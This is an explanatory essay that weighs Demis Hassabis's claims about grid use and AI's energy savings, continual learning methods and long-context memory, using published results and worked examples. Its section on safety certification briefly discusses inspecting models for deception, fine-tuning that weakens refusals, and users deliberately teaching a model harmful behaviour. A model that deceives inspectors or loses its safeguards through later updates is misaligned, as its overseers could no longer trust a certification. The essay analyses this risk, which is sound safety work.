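The usual meaning would be the share of generated electricity that reaches customers. On that reading, the claim is impossible for most rich countries. The US Energy Information Administration puts losses in transmission and distribution at about 5%, so eliminating every loss would deliver only about 5% more. The world average loss is roughly 8%, which is still far too low for the claim to hold.

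The claim makes more sense if it refers to how fully a grid uses its capacity. Operators build grids for the few hours of highest demand, such as on very hot afternoons, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied 22 regional systems that cover about 95% of US peak demand. Average demand was 53% of the peak. If it rose to between 69% and 74%, the same power stations and lines would deliver 30–40% more electricity over a year.

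Norris and colleagues also estimated how much new demand the systems could take if the new customers agreed to cut back when the grid was under strain. The systems could take 76 gigawatts if these customers cut 0.25% of their yearly consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours at full load, and 126 gigawatts if they cut 1%. If they ran all year apart from those cuts, the new customers would use about 660 TWh in the first case and 1,090 TWh in the second. These amounts are 15% and 25% of the 4,390 TWh that the US power sector is expected to generate in 2026, according to the official forecast reported by EconoTimes.

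Hassabis's figure is higher than even the more generous Duke estimate, but not absurdly so. That estimate is also optimistic, because it leaves out bottlenecks in the transmission lines within each region. AI could help with some of these. Operators usually set a line's limit for hot, still weather, but sensors and software can show when wind is cooling the line enough for it to carry more. *Energy and AI* estimated that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide.

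Most of the gain in the Duke study comes from customers being flexible, though, which doesn't require AI. A data centre can switch to batteries or pause a training run. Martucci says developers are already turning to flexibility to get projects through, and the IEA recommends faster connections for those who offer it.

Using spare capacity also doesn't save energy, because power stations run for more hours and burn more fuel. It can shorten the wait for a connection and lower the cost of each unit of electricity, since more customers share the fixed cost of the grid. Hassabis said "energy costs", so he may have meant this lower cost. If so, his point is no reason to think that AI will save more energy than it uses.

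### Energy saved and energy used

The best estimate of AI's possible energy savings comes from the IEA, which calculates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. The agency's 2025 base case had data centres using around 1,200 TWh in 2035, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025). By these estimates, AI could save about three times as much energy as all data centres use, including those that do no AI work.

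This comparison has two problems. The 1,200 TWh excludes the heat that power stations waste in generating it. More importantly, AI may also make the economy grow faster, and a larger economy uses more energy. The IEA estimates that this would add 1–4% to world energy demand in 2035. Data centres would account for about 1% of final energy use, so a growth effect of 2% would cancel the rest of the savings. The IEA's range extends on both sides of 2%, so it doesn't show whether Hassabis is right.

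The savings also depend on energy companies using AI. In an IEA survey, these companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that, so far, AI's energy use is growing faster than the use of AI to save energy.

DeepMind's record shows why a good result in one building is hard to repeat across a country. In 2016 it announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Google owned the buildings and their sensors, and could let the software change the settings. A year later Hassabis suggested to the *Financial Times* that AI might save 10% of Britain's energy use. DeepMind discussed a project with National Grid, which runs the country's transmission network, but the talks ended without one. DeepMind also used AI to forecast the output of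 Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead, and reported in 2019 that this had raised the value of their electricity by about 20%. The gain was in revenue rather than output, because buyers pay more for power that a seller can promise in advance.

AI has helped control fusion experiments. A tokamak is a machine that uses magnets to confine plasma, a gas so hot that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and then connected it to a real tokamak in Lausanne. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that it controlled 19 magnetic coils at once and held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported results from a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their system predicted a type of instability that can end the reaction, and adjusted the machine in time to avoid it.

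These experiments solved control problems but were not meant to generate electricity, and no fusion machine has yet supplied power to a grid. Hassabis told Stebbings that DeepMind was working on fusion with Commonwealth Fusion, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. He thought a breakthrough in some form of nearly free renewable energy could come in five to ten years. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had spoken of ten to fifteen years for a "golden era of discovery" that would include new materials for fusion or solar power. Since he expects AGI within five years, companies would probably have to build it with existing energy sources.

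## Learning after training has ended

Continual learning was the first missing ability Hassabis named on 20VC. When Stebbings asked why models still don't have it, he said nobody had quite worked out how to add new learning to a system that took months to train, although all the leading laboratories were trying. According to the transcript *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he compared this with the brain, which replays the day's memories, probably during sleep, and works some of them into what it already knows, a process neuroscientists call consolidation.

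Hassabis wrote his doctorate on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. At Davos he told Kantrowitz that learning was "synonymous with intelligence", and that the "general" in AGI means being able to learn in any domain. By that standard, a model that stops learning when it is released isn't an AGI, however much it knows.

Developers could easily keep training a model after its release, using the same software that trained it, but the new training can damage what the model learned before.

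### Why networks forget

Many of the weights in a neural network help with many tasks. If a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, each training step adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss on B. This changes weights that A depends on, so the loss on A rises. Because the network sees no more examples of A, training doesn't correct these changes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

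Ordinary pretraining avoids the problem by mixing. Examples of every subject keep turning up throughout, so no subject goes uncorrected for long.

A DeepMind team that included Hassabis published one of the best-known remedies nearly ten years before the podcast. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, already called the lack of continual learning a key barrier to AGI. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, holds each weight near its old value with a force that depends on how much the old task needs it. While learning task B, the network minimises

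$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after training on task A. $F_i$ estimates how sharply A's loss would rise if that weight moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that are more important to task A.

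A network with two weights shows the effect. Both weights are at 0 after task A, and task B would ideally move both to 1. B's loss has a curvature of 1 in each weight. The stiffness $p = \lambda F$ is 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Each weight then minimises $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}p\,\theta^2$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + p}$$

The first weight moves only to 0.1, while the second moves to about 0.91. The table compares this with other ways of training, using $\lambda = 1$ and measuring each loss from its minimum.

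| | First weight | Second weight | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 4.55 | 0 |
| Equal penalties of 4.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The equal penalties have the same total stiffness, 9.1, but do worse on both tasks because they restrict a weight that A hardly needs. In this example, elastic weight consolidation still leaves much of B unlearned. A real network has far more weights than it needs, so it is more likely to have a good solution to B close to the old solution.

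Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier orders, and an equal penalty on every weight kept it from learning new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new orders and remembered the earlier ones, with only a modest growth in errors. The team then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned to play several of them. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) reported a replication in which they again found much less forgetting, along with slightly poorer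 learning of new tasks.

Large language models are a harder case. Their "old task" is a large part of everything people have written, so nearly every weight probably matters to some of it. Each new task also adds its own springs, which leave the weights less free to change for the next one.

### Replay and the loss of plasticity

One of DeepMind's first successes used replay, the process Hassabis described in the brain. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. At each step, DQN stored the current screen, its action, the reward and the next screen. It kept the most recent million frames and trained on small random samples from them.

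Random sampling solved two problems. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns little from each new one. DQN's behaviour also determined which examples it collected next. If moving left looked best, most new examples would come from the left of the screen, and the network could get stuck repeating poor moves. Including older memories kept the examples varied, and the program could use each memory many times.

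According to StationLM, Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that DQN "replayed successful trajectories many times", but the original DQN sampled failures and successes alike. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a later version that replayed important moments more often, with importance measured by how wrong the network's prediction had been. This version beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

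Developers can also counter forgetting in language models with replay, which mixes old training text with the new. But the amount of text to replay grows as the model learns more. If each update replays all the earlier ones, 100 equal updates take 50.5 times as much training as they would without replay. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers with a lot of new data most commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

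Their main finding was a separate problem, which they call loss of plasticity. A network that trains for long enough on changing tasks gradually loses its ability to learn new ones, even when it doesn't have to remember the old ones. To measure this, they made a long series of equally hard tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, one of the simplest kinds.

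A simulated four-legged robot lost plasticity even when its surroundings stayed the same. It was learning to walk with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

Many units in these networks (nodes that combine their inputs according to their weights) had gone dormant, almost never producing an output, and others had become near copies of each other. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It trains the network as usual, but also rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights. It also sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit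 can't disturb the rest of the network at first, and protects it from replacement for a while. In one experiment, replacing about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 was enough to keep the network learning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of the co-authors, has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn all the time. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

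The 2024 experiments don't establish that. In the ImageNet test, the network never went back to its old tasks. In another image test, the team kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Continual backpropagation could make forgetting worse, because it rates each unit by a running average over roughly the last hundred updates. A unit that only an old task needs might look useless after that many updates on new tasks. Plasticity and memory conflict here, and a system that learns for years will need both.

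### Changing the weights of a language model

Since forgetting comes from shared weights, one approach is to change as few of them as possible. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer was a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model runs four searches of this memory, and each search retrieves only a few dozen slots. The model still forgot a lot when training changed only the slots that a new fact used, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general tasks.

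The team at Meta therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. It gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. The sample had 1,000 batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, because $\ln 1 = 0$, however heavily the new text uses it. For a slot that appears in none, the second factor is about 6.9. Only the 500 highest-scoring slots could change at each step.

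The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and its score on a different set of questions fell by 11%. The drop was 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

This is a big improvement, though 1,000 facts isn't many. If every further thousand removed another 11% of the remaining score, less than a third of the original would be left after ten thousand. The model also had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, unlike most models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding such layers to already trained models, again with little forgetting, but the balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

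Choosing the right weights to train doesn't help much if the training text is hard to learn from. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, found that training a 7-billion-weight model directly on a passage raised its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the text in front of it, from only 32.7% to 33.5%. Their system, SEAL, first has the model write study notes, mostly statements that follow from the passage, and then trains the weights on those. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to the best answers. Training on these notes raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly higher than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

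SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting, however. When the model learned one passage after another, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined. The method is also slow, because judging a set of notes requires training the model on them and testing it, which takes 30–45 seconds. The team ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 50 passages and five attempts per passage. Run one at a time, those 500 trials would take four to six hours. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which most new information doesn't come with.

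Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid the slow trials by using the model as its own teacher, although their method still needs a good example answer for every training question. One copy, the student, sees only a question and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, also sees the example answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token, along the answer that the student wrote. In its basic form, the method minimises

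$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the example, $y$ is the student's answer, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. This amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that the model supplies itself. A token that the teacher considers four times as likely as the student does earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. (In practice, the team got better results from a version that compares the two distributions the other way round.)

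Conventional fine-tuning trains a model to copy someone else's wording, which can require large changes unrelated to the new skill. The self-distillation teacher stays closer to the way the model already writes. In one test, its answers differed from the original model's by 0.68 on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for a conventionally fine-tuned model.

To test whether a model could learn new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The model answered 89% of questions entirely correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after conventional fine-tuning. The gap was wider, 98% against 80%, on indirect questions such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. This suggests that the model could use the facts and hadn't just memorised answers. With self-distillation,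 a single model also learned three skills in sequence (chemistry questions, using software tools and medical reasoning) and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with conventional fine-tuning lost each skill as it learned the next.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the compute of conventional fine-tuning and four times as long. It needs a model that is good at learning from an example in its context window. On a model with 3 billion weights, it did worse than conventional fine-tuning, but it was four points ahead at 7 billion and seven points ahead at 14 billion. That trend is encouraging for much larger models, although the team didn't test any. Models still forgot some of what they knew. The method was also poor at changing a model's general way of working, such as by teaching it to reason at length when it hadn't before.

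Two papers from the second half of 2026 examine the method. *iSDFT* (2026) calls the original version a "maximum-plasticity choice" because that version treats the teacher as the complete target rather than just a direction to move in. The paper proposes a more cautious variant. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that self-distillation and conventional fine-tuning differ little when there is only one task to learn. That doesn't fit easily with the gains of four and seven points, which came from training on a single task. But the theory rests on simplifying assumptions, and it is consistent with the idea that the main benefit of self-distillation is retention.

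Google's most ambitious published proposal would redesign the network itself. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard language model as having parts that work at only two speeds. Its attention layers, which relate the tokens in the context window to each other, adapt to every new token. Its feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, don't change after training ends. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which people keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

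Their alternative is a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might change every few hundred tokens and a slow one only after a million. Fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon overwrite it. Slow blocks retain information longer, so the system can use them to recover part of what a fast block loses. Only a small share of the weights changes at any time, which limits the computation needed. Developers can start from the weights of an ordinary trained model.

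Google built a test model called Hope along these lines. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and found details in long texts better than several rival designs. Behrouz and Mirrokni call it a proof of concept, which seems right. The two tests give little evidence about whether it could keep learning for months. The design is inspired by the brain, but it copies only the quick consolidation that happens during or soon after an experience, and leaves out the later replay in sleep that Hassabis talked about.

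### Changed weights and saved notes

Many products that seem to learn from their users mostly do so by saving notes. An agent can write down what went wrong today, tidy the file overnight and read it before starting work tomorrow. At Y Combinator, Garry Tan spoke of "dream cycles at night" and of cobbling continual learning together with duct tape. Hassabis found the dream cycles "pretty cool" but agreed that the approach was makeshift. He told Kantrowitz that Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, was a baby step, and that he ideally wanted something that "actually changes the model over time".

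If deleting a model's notes erases everything it learned after training, its weights never changed.

Notes are often good enough for facts. In the natural disasters test, a model that could look up the right article got 91% of the answers entirely right, slightly more than the one that had learned the facts through self-distillation. Notes are also easy to read, correct and delete, but they work less well for skills. A page of advice on chess helps a beginner much less than a thousand games, and a model that has to learn the habits of an unfamiliar workplace would probably also learn much more from practice than from notes.

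Changing the weights for each user would also prevent operators from answering many people in one pass through the same weights, and a full copy of a large model for every user would take up a lot of memory. Small add-ons like LoRA would need much less memory, but training with LoRA caused a great deal of forgetting in the Meta experiment.

Frequent model releases make frozen weights less of a handicap. A new model can know about recent events and have better general skills, but it won't know how one particular company does its accounts. That supports Hassabis's narrower claim that the lack of continual learning holds back agents, though it hasn't stopped general progress.

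### What a convincing test would measure

A good test would follow one model through a long series of updates and measure what it gains, what it loses and what each update costs. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the model's score on task $j$ after update $k$, with task 0 standing for everything it could do before. Then

$$\text{gain}_k = a_{k,k} - a_{k-1,k} \qquad\qquad \text{loss}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(a_{j,j} - a_{k,j}\right)$$

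The gain is how much the latest update improved the task it was meant to teach. The loss is how far the model has fallen, on average, from the score it had on each earlier task just after learning it. If the tasks are equally hard, shrinking gains mean the model is losing plasticity, while growing losses mean it is forgetting. Researchers need to report both, because a model that never changes has no loss, and a model that forgets every earlier task can still have large gains.

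The number of tasks a model learns in sequence matters as much as its scores. Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and they tested sequences of up to 5,000. The self-distillation experiment used three skills, which is too few to reveal it, while a model that updated every night would go through 365 rounds in its first year.

A fair test would also compare the model with a frozen model that has good notes and with a new model trained from scratch on all the data. The experiments on language models described here used models with at most 14 billion weights. They show that developers can greatly reduce forgetting over short series of updates, but none covered anything close to a year of use.

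### What a safety certificate would cover

Later in the interview, Hassabis proposed that independent bodies such as the UK's AI safety institute should test advanced models for undesirable traits, especially deception. A model that passed would get something like a "kite mark", the British symbol for products that meet a standard, and people and companies could then safely build on it. He didn't connect this idea with continual learning, but the two are hard to combine. Inspectors test one particular set of weights, and if those weights later change, the model in use is no longer the one they certified.

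The change might be harmful, because developers use the later stages of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model can forget this like anything else. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened their refusals. The results on forgetting in language models offer little reassurance. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for lost abilities with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and following instructions, none of which tests whether a model still refuses to help with a crime. A small average change in a model's answers could also hide a large change in its response to a few rare requests.

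Learning from users adds the risk that someone will deliberately teach the model something harmful. The self-distillation experiments used expert examples, and the paper leaves learning from ordinary conversations to future work. If every customer's copy learned separately, there would soon be millions of different models to inspect.

Developers could release what a model learns in batches, testing each batch first. This would keep the certificate meaningful, but the model would learn only as often as inspectors could test it. Companies already release new versions in much this way. Developers could also limit which parts of the model can change. With sparse memory, for example, they could record which slots each update altered and restore the old values if something went wrong. Inspectors might then certify the fixed part of the model and the rules for updating the rest. They would still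 need to show that no permitted update could undo the safeguards, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for a large network.

The notes an agent writes to itself pose a milder version of the same problem. An agent with fixed weights can behave differently after a month of writing itself instructions, so even today a test on release day doesn't cover all of its later behavior. But an inspector can read the notes, or delete them to restore the model that passed the test.

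## Memory beyond the context window

Agents read their notes through the context window, which Hassabis considers a crude substitute for memory. *Demis Hassabis* records him telling Stebbings that long windows were "a bit brute force" because people "just put everything in them", and that there were still interesting architectures to invent.

Hassabis gave his reasons at Y Combinator. A window fills up with unimportant or wrong information, according to StationLM. Even if a machine could hold tens of millions of tokens perfectly, finding the right ones for a particular decision would still take work. A million tokens hold 20 minutes of live video, so no current window could cover the month or two an assistant would need to understand what is going on in someone's life.

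During 2026, engineers made much more progress on how much a model can hold than on choosing what is worth holding.

### What a window stores

In each attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token in the window. The key is a list of numbers that helps the layer judge whether the token is relevant, and the value is a list that carries the token's information. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query $q$, compares it with every key $k_i$, and takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

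$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets.

The model saves the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache. For each token it takes up

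$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times d \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The factor of 2 covers the key and the value, and each head is a separate set of keys and values within a layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers with 8 such heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. For a model of this design, a full million-token window would need 328 gigabytes of cache for one user. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the cache alone would require three chips.

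At Hassabis's video rate, a 16-hour day of video comes to 48 million tokens, and a month comes to about 1.4 billion. Storing that month would take 470 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 3,000 H200 GPUs.

A longer window also gives each relevant token more competition. Suppose that one useful token's score, the exponent in the formula, is 10 higher than that of every other token. In a window of $n$ tokens its weight is

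$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

This is 96% in a window of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in a window of a million. The token would need a lead of about 17 to get back to 96%. Real models do far better than this example suggests because they have many layers and heads that can sharpen the contrast, but they have to learn to do that at long lengths.

### Finding one fact and combining many

In early tests, models had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Leading models became nearly perfect at this, and *SCOUT* (2026) warns that such scores create an "illusion" that long context is a solved problem.

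OpenAI's MRCR test is harder. A long conversation contains several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared results from March 2026 with eight identical requests and up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems fair for the problem of finding a passage in text.

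Good models can also combine two plainly stated facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid pairs of facts among unrelated sentences and asked questions that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every text length up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens.

Combining many facts is much harder. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tested several models on both skills at a million tokens for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its open model. It tested combining with CorpusQA, whose questions require calculations using information from across a whole collection of documents.

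| | Finding (MRCR) | Combining (CorpusQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

The MRCR scores are not comparable with those from March because the set-up was different. Every model did worse at combining, but the ranking is the same in both columns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored almost four times as high at combining when it could reason at length, even though its weights and window were the same.

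These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra. MRCR is the only long-context test in OpenAI's announcement, so it's unclear whether Astra improved as much at combining information.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to work out what makes some questions about long texts harder than others. They gathered 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and located the evidence for each answer. They call the share of the text that the evidence takes up its scope, and measure how scattered it is by

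$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

where $L$ is the length of the text, $S$ is the number of evidence tokens, and $H$ is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Two passages of 200 tokens at opposite ends of a 100,000-token text have a scope of only 0.4% but a dispersion of 1. The team also counted how many steps of reasoning depend on one another. Looking up when two films came out counts as one step, because a model can do both lookups separately, and comparing the dates is a second.

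Scores were lower on the longer texts in each task (the 75th percentile) than on the shorter ones (the 25th), by 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.0 points when it was scattered. The paper's abstract describes the second decline as sharp, which overstates a two-point drop. Scores fell about as much when questions needed more evidence or more steps. These results are correlations between different questions. Showing that scattering causes errors would require moving the same evidence around in the same text.

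The effects may be larger in longer texts. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on up to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond that some held up and others dropped sharply. Reasoning models declined less. Performance can also drop without the text getting longer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several simple tasks with 128,000-token texts, but did much worse when the tasks became harder.

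### Retrieval and notes

Engineers have several ways to avoid putting everything in the context window or to reduce the computing resources it needs. These methods differ mainly in what information they keep and what selects it.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | All the original text, outside the model | For each question, every passage below a cut-off | Similarity between passage and question |
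| Agent notes | What the model writes down | Details it leaves out, unless the originals stay searchable | The model, as it works |
| Compressed and sparse attention | One blended entry for each block of tokens | Differences between tokens in a block | Scoring that the model learned in training |
| Memory that learns while reading | A fixed quantity of numbers | Older and less surprising material | An update rule tuned in training |
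| Lookup tables inside the model | Knowledge about short phrases | Anything that came up after training | Training |
| Recursive calls | The full text, in a file | Whatever the partial answers leave out | The model, through code it writes |

Retrieval is the most common method. Software cuts documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It also turns the user's question into an embedding and puts the passages with the closest embeddings into the context window.

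This works well when one passage contains the answer. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on 609 news articles, cut into 6,296 passages, with questions that needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten closest passages included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

Simple probability explains most of that gap. If a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each fact, it finds at least one of two facts 75% of the time and both 25% of the time. With three facts, the figures are 87.5% and 12.5%. The measured results lie between these figures. To find all three facts 90% of the time, a search would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

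Searching by similarity also works poorly when the link between question and answer isn't in the text. For example, the team asked which character cannot eat brandade. The answer is in a sentence about Stuart having been vegan for years, and the model has to know that brandade contains fish. For two-step questions like this about a million-character text, the software had to return over 200,000 characters to be sure of including the evidence, so retrieval didn't save much reading.

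The same three models answered 44–60% of the news questions correctly with ten retrieved passages, and 78–86% when given the right articles in full along with 20 irrelevant ones. This overstates the advantage of long windows, because the long-window test always included the right articles. In a fairer comparison, both methods used the same 11 research papers. Reading all the papers still beat retrieval for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the test had only 38 answerable questions. The team did not test systems that rewrite the question or search several times. Those should do better, since an agent can often use the first fact it finds to search for the next.

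Agents also have to remember their own work. Earlier versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaced the history with a summary when the context window filled up, then later summarised that summary along with the newer work. If each round kept 90% of the details, about 35% would be left after ten rounds. According to OpenAI, the lost details can include why an attempted fix failed, which an agent needs to know before trying it again.

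OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can still search the earlier windows. If the notes leave out a test result, the agent can look it up, but only if something prompts it to search. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

A note also has to override what the model learned in training when the two conflict. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by inserting a fact that contradicted general knowledge and asking a question that depended on that fact. They tested two open models. The share of correct answers fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

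### Changing the memory inside the model

DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache by using two kinds of attention layer, which mostly alternate. The first kind merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves. For each new token, a small scoring network selects which entries to read, up to 1,024 in the larger version of the model. With a million tokens, the layer stores 250,000 entries and reads 0.4% of them. The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the detail of recent text. The cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a standard design with 8 heads would need.

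Reading fewer entries also reduces competition between tokens. Among 1,024 entries, one that scores 10 higher than the others gets 96% of the weight, provided the scoring network selected it.

DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shrinks the cache further by sharing one set of entries across several layers and storing most of the numbers in 4 bits. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. The computation for each new token rises by only a quarter as the window grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. At 890 bytes per token, Hassabis's month of video would take 1.3 terabytes instead of 470, although the model accepts only a million tokens at a time.

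DeepSeek's approach is close to what Hassabis had asked for in Davos. According to Kantrowitz, he wanted more efficient context windows that store only the important things, as the brain does. DeepSeek's models instead store everything in a compressed form that loses a little detail, and read only what seems important. The lost detail may hurt results on long inputs. DeepSeek-V4's performance on MRCR was stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declined beyond that, but most uncompressed models also declined there.

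Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google proposed a memory that never grows at all in *Titans* (2025). It is a small neural network inside the model that goes on learning as the model reads, while the main weights stay fixed. For each token, this network $M$ tries to predict the value from the key, and then corrects itself:

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \left\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \right\rVert^2$$

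Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets and $\theta_t$ sets how strongly it learns. The correction is proportional to the error, which the paper calls surprise. If the right value is 1 and the memory predicts 0.9, the correction is a tenth as large as if it had predicted 0. The full version also carries some surprise over from one token to the next, because what follows an unexpected event is often worth remembering too.

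Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans could find facts in more than 2 million tokens, in experimental models with under a billion weights. Mirrokni and Behrouz later built on the idea in Hope. But a memory of fixed size can hold only a limited amount. If it had 100 million weights of 2 bytes each, it would have about one bit for each token in a month of video. It would have to discard nearly everything, and surprise is an imperfect guide to what matters. Static on a television screen is very hard to predict but not worth remembering, and a friend's remark that she has stopped eating meat may be worth remembering even if it isn't surprising.

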